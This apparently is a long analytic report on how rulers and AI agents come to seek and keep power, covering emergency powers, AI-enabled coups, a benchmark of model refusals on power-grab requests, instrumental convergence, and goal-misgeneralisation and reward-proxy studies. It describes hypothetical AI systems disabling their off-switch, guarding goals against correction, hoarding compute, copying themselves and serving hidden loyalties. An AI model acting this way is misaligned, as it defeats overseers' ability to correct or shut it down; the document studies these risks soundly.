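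An expiry date forces a decision about whether to keep a power, but it doesn't guarantee that the power will be given up. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set expiry dates for sixteen surveillance powers. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent and extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020 after several more extensions.

Whether a leader gives back extraordinary power depends heavily on who has to act when it is due to expire. An American national emergency expires after a year, but the president can renew it by publishing a notice. Congress can end it by passing a resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 Donald Trump twice vetoed resolutions to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so if every senator votes, 34 of the 100 are enough to keep an emergency in force. If emergencies ended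 unless Congress renewed them, the president would need a majority in both chambers to keep one.

Giving the decision to another body doesn't always help, though. France's National Convention renewed the Committee of Public Safety's powers every month while armed crowds and arrests made refusal dangerous. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* reports that governments were more likely to break the constitution where a second chamber had to approve the emergency. Perhaps a government that expects to lose the vote is tempted to skip it. Strict rules can also push governments towards other laws. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless parliament extends it, and every extension after the first needs a 60 per cent majority. During the pandemic the government instead used a disaster law, which let a minister extend the restrictions month by month for two years.

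Courts have been a weak check on presidents who want to stay in office. Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, after he had already changed the constitution to get a second. Versteeg and colleagues found no other case since 2000 in which a court stopped such an attempt. Niger's court tried but failed. In 30 per cent of the successful attempts, courts helped the president stay.

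Dividing command of the armed forces can protect a ruler as well as restrain him. The political scientist Erica De Bruin reported in 2018 that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers with armed forces outside the regular military's command, though creating such a force made a coup attempt more likely in the next year. These forces help stop generals from seizing power, but they can also help a ruler stay in office when he should leave. Dividing command would restrain the ruler only if some of the forces answered to someone else.

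### Safe exits

Leaders who expect prison or death after leaving have a reason to stay even if they no longer want the office. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents more readily obey term limits that let them run again later. They add that a president's time out of office lets rivals grow stronger. But relying too much on such limits is risky. Vladimir Putin spent four years as Russia's prime minister under a president he controlled, then returned to the presidency. Still, a successor often pursues his own plans, and four of the six attempts to rule through one failed.

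International justice offers a rough test of whether rulers are more willing to give up power when they expect to be safe afterward. In October 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, which showed that a ruler might face trial abroad years after stepping down. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric found that after 1998, leaders responsible for atrocities became much less likely than other leaders to go into exile. This fits the idea that some rulers stay because they are afraid. But promising safety to a murderous ruler denies justice to his victims.

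### Needing other people

The best-supported check in these studies is that a leader needs many people to cooperate. In the vast majority of failed attempts to evade term limits, the president gave up or lost because of widespread popular resistance. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their legislatures. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba withdrew his support for an amendment the day before parliament was to receive it, because he realised it might fail. The study covers only actual attempts, so it omits leaders like Rawlings, who expected to lose and never tried.

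A legislature can end emergency rule within hours, as South Korea's did in December 2024. On the night of 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution required him to lift it if a majority of the Assembly asked. Crowds gathered outside, many soldiers avoided using force, and 190 of the 300 members got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The constitutional rule could have failed if the soldiers had cleared the chamber as ordered.

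In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Today, anyone who seizes power needs soldiers to enforce orders and officials to run the state, and those people can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might not need them. Davidson and his colleagues worry especially about systems built to be loyal to one leader, secret loyalties in systems that appear to serve everyone, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems.

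Suppose a coup needs twenty officers, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that all twenty agree is 12 per cent. If AI can replace eighteen of them, the chance that the other two agree is 81 per cent. Real officers watch what the others do, so their choices are not independent, but the plotters would still have fewer people to persuade. Copies of one AI model would probably behave much more alike than officers do. If the model obeyed the plotters, a thousand copies might give no more protection than one.

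The plotters' opponents may have AI systems too. Armies still depend heavily on people, and a general strike would still hurt a government that needed workers. The danger that Davidson and his colleagues describe grows as AI and robots take over the work of soldiers and other workers, because refusing to work puts less pressure on a government that needs fewer people.

### Would AI systems refuse?

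The uniformity of AI models could also help, because if a model refused to take part in a coup, every copy might refuse, and the plotters would lose their whole workforce at once. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) provides some early evidence on how readily models help people shift power. It tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests of three kinds. The user wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, to make someone else lose power, or to take power from someone else, which the paper calls power grabbing. A further 192 requests shifted no power but involved other things models tend to refuse.

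| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| Make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| No shift of power | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs more often than the other two kinds of power-shifting request. Refusals also rose with the number of people who would lose power, from 13.8 per cent when the target was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society. The researchers found no such rise for requests that shifted no power, so general caution probably doesn't explain the pattern. The models also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent.

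Even so, the models helped with most of the requests to take power from a society. Some of that help may be harmless, since the requests named no illegal or harmful methods and people take power from others legitimately whenever they win an election. But the refusal rate for all power-shifting requests ranged from 1.0 per cent to 35.1 per cent across models. Someone planning a power grab can choose which model to use, so the average refusal rate matters less than the lowest rate among models capable enough to help.

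Martorell and colleagues recorded only the first reply to each request, so a persistent user might have got more help. They also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and a preliminary check of eight models suggested that models refuse less often when they reason. A model that gives advice on a coup might still refuse to carry one out, just as a soldier might explain how armies seize parliaments but refuse to seize one.

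A model's refusals protect people only if those in charge of the model can't easily remove them. A president who wanted obedient soldiers in 2024 had to rely on the existing ones, but a government or company with its own AI system could retrain it until it obeyed. Davidson and his colleagues therefore recommend that developers train AI systems not to assist illegitimate seizures of power, that outside experts check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that several independent groups have access to the most powerful ones. Each measure would make anyone trying to seize power depend on other people again.

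## Would an agent with a fixed objective turn means into ends?

Most theories of power-seeking machines assume an agent with a fixed objective, a terminal goal that stays the same while the agent acts. An ideal agent also always picks the action with the best expected result by that objective. For such an agent, power remains a means by definition, because the agent gives power up whenever that would serve the objective better.

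We can't tell from this definition whether a real agent's objective would stay fixed. A machine that can rewrite its own program might also be able to rewrite its goal, though the usual answer is that an ideal agent would not want to.

### Guarding the goal

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. This change is a disaster by the agent's original goal, because the agent will now spend its future destroying books. An agent that foresees this has reason to protect its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes by how much it wants them.

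Coming to want power for its own sake would be a change of goal too, so an ideal agent has reason to prevent it. The woman in the opening section who is saving for a house shows why. Someone offers her a pill that will make her love her bank balance for itself, so that she never buys the house. She could judge the offer in two ways:

By her present wants: U₀(s₁) + U₀(s₂) + U₀(s₃) + …

By her wants at the time: U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + U₃(s₃) + …

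Here s₁ is her situation in the first year, U₀ is the utility function she has when she decides, and U₁ is the one she will have in the first year. If she refuses the pill, she gets 250 points from living in the house, as before. If she takes it, her balance grows by 20,000 a year for thirty years. The balance gives her no points in the first year and 4 more each year after that, reaching 116 in the last.

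| | By her present wants | By her wants at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the pill | 250 | 250 |
| Take the pill | 0 | 1,740 |

An agent that judges by its present wants refuses the pill, while one that judges by the wants it will have afterwards takes it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved a general version of this, concluding that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees what a modification would do and judges the future by its current utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had shown that at least one of such an agent's best plans leaves its goal unchanged, and Everitt and colleagues showed that essentially all of them do.

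They also describe an agent of the other kind, whose designers want it to play chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum whatever happens. It then loses interest in chess and only needs to stop anyone from changing its utility function back. The agent has lost its original goal but still has a reason to hold on to power, much as critics say of failed revolutionary governments. Even here, though, power is a means of protecting its maximum utility.

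Omohundro allowed three exceptions to his argument. Two are obscure, and one of these involves a utility function that rewards its own alteration. The third, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, shows how an agent could deliberately turn a means into an end. An agent that faces rivals might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and let them see it. It would then want to retaliate even at a loss to itself, so its threats would be credible and might deter attacks. By the same reasoning, an agent might make itself value its territory for its own sake to deter others from trying to take it. An ideal agent with a fixed objective could not do this, but only because its objective by definition never changes.

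Many learning systems also fall outside the argument. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the agent must use a model of the world to judge future scenarios by its current utility function, it must be able to predict how self-modification would change its behaviour, and its reward function must not itself favour modification. An agent that learns values from experience without a model fails the first condition. The chimpanzee that learned to value tokens under the temporal-difference rule was this kind of learner, so it could not have foreseen the change in what it valued or guarded against it.

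### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler reject the argument for goal preservation, even for perfectly rational agents. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to hold whatever an agent's goals are. They argue that an agent can drop a goal without ever failing to take a required means to a goal it has.

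In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic retells one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. By the second day she no longer wants the wall blue, so she leaves it unfinished. Southan and his colleagues argue that she never neglects a means to a goal she has at the time.

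The obvious objection is that Marian neglects a necessary means on the first day by not pressing the button. Southan and his colleagues accept that it would normally be irrational to make sure that you will later lack a necessary means, such as a paintbrush, but they make an exception when the means is having the goal itself. If Marian's plan fails because she gives up the goal, it fails only once the goal is no longer hers. The critic replies that irrationality lies in neglecting a necessary means, not in failing, and that on the first day Marian could see that the wall would be blue only if she kept her goal.

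The critic's reply seems right if Marian wants the wall to be blue, because it will stay unpainted whether she loses her brush or loses interest in painting. The exception makes more sense if she instead wants only to succeed at whatever goal she has at the time, but few people who worry about AI have that kind of want in mind.

Another possible answer comes from a separate debate about how people pursue ends over time. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian could be irrational over the two days even if Southan and his colleagues are right about each day.

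In the same LessWrong discussion, Southan says that keeping a goal can be perfectly rational, since it usually helps to achieve the goal. He argues only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid dropping it, and he accepts that AI systems might keep their goals for other reasons. Gallow gives some support to the older view, since he finds that even agents with random desires lean towards choices that preserve those desires.

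How a machine scores the future matters most for predicting its behaviour, whichever side is right about the word "irrational". If it scores the future by its present goal, it will press Marian's button. It will then resist coming to value power for its own sake, but it will also resist engineers who want to correct a bad goal. If it gives no weight to whether a goal is achieved after it drops that goal, means-end reasoning alone gives it no reason to resist either change.

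### One game of chess, or as many as possible

How much power an agent with a fixed goal seeks depends heavily on whether the goal can be finished. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, points out that a machine whose only purpose is to win a game of chess has reason to avoid shutdown only until the game ends.

Extra power during the game is worth little if the machine is already likely to win. The value of the extra power is

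(p₁ − p₀) × W − C

where p₀ is the chance of winning without it, p₁ is the chance with it, W is the worth of a win and C is the cost of getting the power, all measured by the machine's own objective. If more computers would raise the chance from 0.99 to 0.995, they are worth 0.5 per cent of a win. If a win is worth 1,000 points, the machine will give up at most 5 points for them. However much more power it gets, it can never gain more than the 10 points it stands to lose by having a 1 per cent chance of failure. After the game the computers are worth nothing.

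By the same sum, the machine would steal the computers only if the chance that people would catch it and stop it playing was below about 1 in 200. If nobody could catch it and the objective doesn't penalize stealing, it would still steal them for the 5 points.

The chess robot in Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) has an open-ended objective, because its utility function rewards winning as many games as possible. With twice the computers, it might win 2,000 games instead of 1,000, so it would accept almost a 50 per cent chance of losing everything to get the extra computers. It would then have the same reason to double them again, so it would always have a use for more power. Some open-ended goals have the opposite effect. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

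An agent may seek vast resources even when its goal can be finished. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* describes a program whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and that could turn the Earth into computers to do it. The program would have no use for those computers after finding a proof, but by then it would be too late to save anyone living on Earth. A time limit reduces this risk more than an end point alone, because a machine that must finish by nine o'clock gains nothing from a plan that takes until next year.

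A machine also might not return its power when it had finished. If its objective is complete and doesn't count anything that happens afterwards, it scores the same whether it keeps the computers or gives them back. It passes the simple test from the opening section because it stops pursuing power, but its owners may still have to take the computers back themselves.

With an open-ended objective, the difference between wanting power as a means and wanting it for itself can take a very long time to appear. Suppose a machine has one factory and thirty years to make as many paperclips as it can. Each year it can use all its factories either to make paperclips or to double the number of factories. Its best plan is to build factories for at least the first 28 years. During that time it makes no paperclips and behaves exactly like a machine that wants factories for their own sake.

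If there is no final year and later paperclips count as much as earlier ones, the machine has no best plan. Whatever year it plans to start making paperclips, waiting another year would be better, so a machine that always chose the better option would never start. The Social Democratic leaders who kept putting off a general strike could have done so for the same reason, without valuing delay for its own sake.

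Whether a machine wants factories as a means or as an end matters for bargaining, though people who have lost their land to the factories might reasonably not care. A machine that wants paperclips should trade its factories for more paperclips if it trusts the offer, while a machine that wants factories will refuse. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that whether an AI attacks people depends on what it expects from conflict compared with cooperation. An AI that might lose therefore has less motive to fight. People could reduce that motive further by making cooperation more attractive, as long as the AI is not yet strong enough to be sure of victory.

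### Does a machine need to want power?

In 2019 the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a *Scientific American* opinion piece, "Don't Fear the Terminator", that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. In their view, humans have that wish because they evolved as social animals that competed for rank, and a machine without this history has no reason to share it unless someone builds it in.

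LeCun's post about the piece led to a long argument with other researchers, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell answered with a toy world like those used in the power-seeking theorems. A robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. There is a small probability that a human will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The robot's best policy is to press the button. Parlons Futur reprints Russell's point that pressing it requires "no desire for power" and no survival instinct, only the desire to fetch the coffee.

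LeCun replied that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can then turn it off. He also thought it would be very foolish to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that designers could add new terms to the objective if the machine misbehaved.

Russell is right that a machine can seek control without wanting to dominate anyone. But his robot receives no penalty for pressing the button, and a large enough penalty for harming people would change the answer. LeCun's first reply works much better for a robot fetching one cup of coffee than for one that has to keep a whole city supplied. His last reply conflicts with the argument for goal preservation, because a robot that judges the future by its present objective has reason to stop designers from adding new terms to that objective.

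In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner thinks that both sides were confused about what they disagreed on. He says they should have first agreed on a task environment and on which objectives a machine was likely to have, then debated how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal. This would have made the dispute clearer, though people might still disagree about which objectives are likely.

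Yudkowsky partly agrees with LeCun and Zador about human nature. If evolution made people change when they gain power, a machine without that history need not change in the same way. In 2008 he wrote about hypothetical AI systems with no built-in tendency to be corrupted by power. But he draws a different conclusion, that a machine can be dangerous simply because it is indifferent to human values, since it might take resources that people need. The idealistic rebel in his evolutionary story is harmless until he becomes chief, whereas a machine with a bad fixed objective would be dangerous from the start, even before it had the means to do harm.

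### Agents with more than one goal

Most of these arguments give the machine a single goal, such as fetching coffee or making paperclips. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that staying on may serve one of an agent's goals but harm others, the same kind of objection he made with his bank robbery example. An assistant might want both to finish a report and to respect its user's wishes. If the user tells it to stop, it will stop if finishing is worth 10 points to it and respecting the request is worth 30, and carry on if the numbers are reversed. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe for humanity would set back many goals an agent might have.

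If an ideal agent has several goals and weighs them in a fixed way, they work as one fixed objective, and power is still a means to that objective unless power is one of the goals.

Giving an agent the right preferences about shutdown can also be difficult. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its shutdown button, stop the button from being pressed, or leave it alone. Under Thornley's assumptions, the agent will stop the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button.

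Thorstad responds with the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog wants to eat it, but may still prefer to drop it once asked. Similarly, a machine might prefer to stay on but prefer to stop if asked. Its designers would still have to make sure that it didn't avoid being asked, as a cleverer dog might by eating out of its owner's sight.

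In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that no realistic intelligence could maximise a single complete utility function, because the world contains too many interacting variables for a machine to calculate the value of every outcome. Following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, he describes pursuing a goal as keeping many variables within acceptable limits, as an animal does with its temperature, water and food. He also argues that large language models get their goals from users' prompts and have no drive of their own to survive or dominate, and concludes that the argument from instrumental convergence does not apply to them.

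Fourie also doubts that AI systems have a single end, because designers, the companies that deploy them and users can each impose different ends that may conflict. Unlike Heylighen, he still expects such systems to seek the means their ends require.

Fourie's conclusion is more convincing here. Even a machine that doesn't score every possible future can work out that it can't finish a job after someone has switched it off. Keeping variables within limits removes one reason to gather ever more power, since a room at 20 degrees needs no more heating. But the room will cool again when the heating stops, so a machine that has to keep it warm always has a reason to stay on and to secure a supply of fuel.

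## Can training turn a means into an end?

The agents in the last section had a fixed objective, but a neural network gets any goals it has from training. After each batch of attempts, the training method adjusts the network to make it more likely to repeat whatever it did before a reward. If successful attempts usually involved collecting tools, money or permissions, training makes collecting them more likely too. The network's goals are whatever training reinforced, so they may include collecting these things, which was originally a means.

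Training can turn a means into an end even when the reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. The reward can also be wrong, if it gives points for a means as well as for the end.

### Keys and chests

In 2019 Matthew Barnett suggested a maze with keys and chests as a simple way to catch a trained agent pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues built it as a video game for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their agent picked up any key it walked over, and each key opened one chest and then disappeared. The agent got a reward for each chest it opened but none for collecting keys.

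During training, the mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Suppose a maze has three keys and six chests. An agent that pursues chests will fetch the three keys and open three chests. An agent that pursues keys, and opens a chest whenever it passes one, will do about as well because chests are common. The two agents earn such similar rewards that training does little to favour one over the other.

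For the test, Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio. With six keys and three chests, half the keys were useless, but the agents routinely went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, which gained them nothing and delayed the reward. The top right corner of the screen displayed the keys an agent was already carrying. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach those pictures instead of opening the remaining chests.

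By the test from the opening section, these agents pursued keys for their own sake, since they kept collecting them when another key could open nothing. It is less clear that this was conversion, because the agents would first have had to pursue keys only as a means. The researchers ran the test after training, and the agents may have pursued keys for their own sake from early on. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys may have been easier to learn than opening chests because the agents succeeded at it more often. For a similar reason, the simulated animals of Singh and his colleagues did best when opening boxes was rewarding in itself.

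Measuring what an agent has learned to value doesn't always reveal what it will do. In another of the researchers' games, the coin that brought the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Each agent had one part that estimated the value of its situation and another that chose its actions. The first part gave the highest values to standing beside the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

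### Shields when the monsters are gone

A key gives an agent only modest power. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, describes an experiment with something closer to security. In a simple game, an agent gains a point for each apple it eats and loses one whenever a monster runs into it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points. When a monster hits an agent that has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best plan is therefore to gather shields while there are monsters and apples once there are none.

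One agent was trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and then played for 200 steps. It often kept gathering shields after destroying all the monsters, and it ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. It still ate some apples, so its behaviour fell somewhere between the intended goal and a constant preference for shields.

The agent received points for apples in training and never for a shield, so it had the information it needed to learn the right goal. But always preferring shields works well in a game that ends while monsters are still around, so training did little to discourage that preference. A government that has only ruled in wartime might keep its emergency powers for a similar reason.

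It is less clear that this agent knew the shields had become useless. It could see that there were no monsters on the board, but its short games had given it very little experience of such a board. The keys are better evidence, because an agent that has opened every chest but one can use only one more key.

Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system if it acts in ways that serve that goal well. They don't claim that the network represents the goal internally or desires it. Both experiments are also early and used small agents. Langosco and colleagues could train each of their agents in about thirty hours on a single graphics processor.

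### A small error in the reward

In both games the reward was correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines what happens when the reward is slightly wrong because reward has been confused with value, the future reward that a state leads to.

The example is a world with three states. In the common state, the agent gains and loses nothing. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε at each step. It then reaches the instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point at every step. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which is worth M points and always leads back to the common state.

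The designer wants the agent to earn the highest average reward per step over an endless future. Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on will spend an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal, so each round takes 102 steps. Its true average is

(0 − 1 + 100) / 102 ≈ 0.97

Now suppose the designer writes a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true one, that gives 5 points at the instrumental goal instead of −1 but is otherwise correct.

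| What the agent does | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves on | (0 + 5 + 100) / 102 ≈ 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | 5 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy will go to the instrumental goal and stay there. Its true average of −1 is the lowest possible in this world. The terminal goal still offers twenty times as many points as the instrumental one, but the agent can collect them only once every 102 steps, while it can collect the instrumental goal's 5 points at every step. Even 1 point at the instrumental goal would keep the agent there, because moving on would then bring an average of only 101/102 points per step.

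The instrumental goal has a high value because an agent that has reached it no longer has to wait. The wait lasts 100 steps on average and each step is worth 0.97, so the instrumental goal is worth about 97 points more than the common state. The terminal goal is worth about 99 more. Marklund and colleagues describe the confusion of reward with value as a mixture:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

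β is the degree of confusion and ranges from just above 0 to 1. The whole proxy can also be shifted or rescaled, since neither changes which policy is best. The proxy with 5 points at the instrumental goal has a β of about 0.06. With these values of M and ε, any β above about 0.02 makes the agent stay.

The paper's first theorem generalises this to any fixed degree of confusion, however small: an agent that maximises the proxy will have a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof holds when ε is less than β/3 and M is more than 9/β². If β is 0.1, ε must be below 1/30 and M above 900. These bounds are stricter than necessary, since the agent in the worked example goes wrong well outside them.

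### Where the agent gets stuck

The example suggests two warning signs. The first is that the states people really want are hard to revisit. The second is that another state leads to them, is easy to stay in, and brings less reward than average. Money and office often fit the second description, because people can hold them for years but get much of the benefit only when they use them.

Marklund and colleagues find the same pattern in a 2018 study of Atari games by Borja Ibarz and colleagues. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Its learned reward function gave points for reaching the top rung, because getting there makes later success more likely. The game ends when the agent completes the level, but the agent could stand on the top rung indefinitely, and it stayed there.

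A designer who wants to help an agent learn can also give it a mistaken reward. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race.

Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that treats people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists may ask a patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. A proxy reward learned from transcripts of good therapy might count each short success. A cured patient leaves, so the system would collect more reward by asking for one-minute abstentions indefinitely.

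Marklund and colleagues also describe an agent whose designer wants it to shut down. If it gets points for steps towards shutdown, it has reason to keep taking such steps without finishing. They say that such an agent treats self-preservation as an end in itself. More accurately, it treats the preparations as an end, since it stays on only to earn more points from them. In either case, it resists the shutdown its designer wanted.

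### How people's choices produce the confusion

Engineers often learn a reward function from people because they can't write a good one. In a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the one they prefer. The engineers then find the reward function that best explains these choices. Developers have used versions of this method to train chatbots.

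The usual version assumes that the probability of choosing clip A over clip B is

σ(total reward in A − total reward in B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of one half and a large positive difference into a probability close to 1. But people also care about where a clip is leading. Marklund and colleagues therefore suppose that a person adds the value of the final state to the rewards that came before it.

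Suppose someone watches two one-step clips from the three-state world. Both start in the common state, but one ends at the instrumental goal and the other ends back in the common state. She knows that the instrumental goal leads to 100 points, so she prefers the first clip almost every time. The learning method assumes that she chooses by reward alone, so it assigns the instrumental goal itself a reward about 97 points higher than the common state's, when the true reward is 1 point lower.

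The second theorem shows that this always happens with unlimited data if people compare single steps from the same starting point and the comparisons link all the states. The learned reward then equals the value plus a constant, so β equals 1. The third theorem applies this to the three-state world. For any ε between 0 and 1, an agent that maximises the learned reward will stay at the instrumental goal if M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²). When ε is 0.01, an M slightly above 1 is enough.

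Longer clips contain more actual rewards, so the method learns a mixture of reward and value. Since even a small amount of value can trap the agent, longer clips may not solve the problem.

The example of the woman saving for a house shows how this could matter for power. Her money had high value but brought her no reward. A system that watched her choose overtime instead of an evening off could conclude that she enjoys having money. If it then managed her savings, it might never buy the house.

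These are mathematical results about a very simple world. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the first theorem covers only their example, and that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They also assume an agent that maximises the proxy almost perfectly. A network trained on the same proxy might learn some other goal, for the reasons the keys and shields illustrate, and could turn out better or worse.

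### Power as the thing that training reinforces

Alex Turner, whose theorems appear earlier in this report, argues that training could reinforce the pursuit of power in general. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and without help, and many of these tasks will involve gaining some power, such as money, computing time or access to accounts. Each time a system completes such a task, training will reinforce the actions that gained it power. Turner concludes that there is a decent chance that the resulting system will seek power for its own sake, and not only for its user's benefit.

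Training might turn power into an end more readily than other means, because power helps with many kinds of task and so is reinforced more often. Suppose developers train a system on 1,000 tasks, fifty each of twenty kinds, and extra resources help with 600 of them. Training then reinforces a skill specific to one kind of task, such as drafting invoices, 50 times, but it reinforces getting resources 600 times. The argument is weaker if the developers penalize waste. A system that reserves ten computers for a job that needs one would then lose reward, and training would teach it to reserve fewer.

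Turner imagines a mild case in which an assistant tends to buy slightly more computing time than it needs, bargain too hard and move a little of its user's money into its own account. In a severe case, it would copy itself to other machines "just in case" something happened to the original, and explain that this was the best way to serve the user. The system wouldn't need a long-term plan, and it might otherwise care about people.

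Turner predicted that it would be easier to steer AI agents towards power than towards other goals. He also predicted that agents would seek power in situations unlike those in training, in ways that don't seem to be part of a larger plan. He admitted that both predictions were vague, and said they should apply to systems built within three years.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that he could see no difference between this and an ordinary instrumental drive. He thought both predictions already seemed true and were what anyone would expect of a flexible agent that has to handle many kinds of tasks. Keeping some money or computing time in reserve is sensible even when the agent can't say what it will be for, just as people buy insurance and programmers add checks that are usually unnecessary. Gwern added that every agent has to stop deliberating at some level and act. A muscle contracts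 when it receives a signal, without any purpose of its own, but the movement still serves the person.

Gwern is right that Turner's predictions would not separate the two views. A better test would vary how useful the reserve is. A spare computer is worth having if

p × L − c > 0

where p is the chance that the first computer fails, L is the loss if it fails with no spare and c is the cost of the spare. If L is 100 points and c is 2, the spare is a good purchase when p is 5 per cent and a bad one when p is 1 per cent. An agent that wants spares only as a means should stop buying them when it learns that p has fallen to 1 per cent. If it carries on, it may be following a crude rule that works well on average, which would fit Gwern's account, or it may have learned to pursue computers for themselves, as Turner fears. They would be easier to tell apart if spares were no longer for sale. An agent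 that then found a new way to get some would be doing more than repeating an old rule.

### Knowing that the key is useless

Thorstad accepts that a simple agent that has only played one game may come to pursue keys for their own sake, but he doubts that a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge would do the same. He expects a system's goals to misgeneralise in fewer ways as it grows more capable and meets more situations. He points out that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to hoard keys and ignore chests. When he suggested this strategy to GPT-4o, the model rejected it because the game rewards opened chests.

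He also notes that many examples of misgeneralisation come from very simple systems. Shah and colleagues did report one case in a large language model, DeepMind's Gopher. They gave it ten example conversations in which a computer prompts a user for the values of two unknown letters and then works out a sum. When the sum had no letters, such as 6 + 2, Gopher produced redundant questions like "What's 6?", even though the prompt told it to answer once it had all the values. Questions had been a means of getting the answer, and the model kept producing them when it already had everything it needed. But Gopher is now an old model, and it was copying a pattern from ten examples.

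*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small one that OpenAI released in 2025. The model could see the whole grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the instructions still explained what keys and doors were for.

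In runs without a door, the model picked up the key 17 per cent of the time. It still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of these runs, and about 97 per cent of its moves were the best available. Of the rest, 75 per cent took it towards the key. A random move on a grid would take it towards a given square roughly half the time, so the key seems to have attracted it.

In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in matching grids without a key, though with about a hundred runs of each, this difference could be due to chance.

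Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the task it was given didn't always override this association. If so, its case differs from that of the maze agents, which were rewarded in training for opening chests with keys. A detour of a few steps to get a key is also weak evidence about whether a model would take control of something valuable. But the result weakens Thorstad's reply, because a model that can explain why something is useless may still pursue it some of the time. His argument is stronger on the size of the problem, since this model ignored the useless key in 83 per cent of runs.

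### Training that makes the means useless

If agents pursue keys because keys were always useful in training, the obvious remedy is to include situations where keys aren't useful. This has worked in several simple games. Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels, and their agents became much better at pursuing the coin instead of running to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on games of 100 steps, long enough for it to experience a board without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, it picked up shields only about as often as an agent that moved at random.

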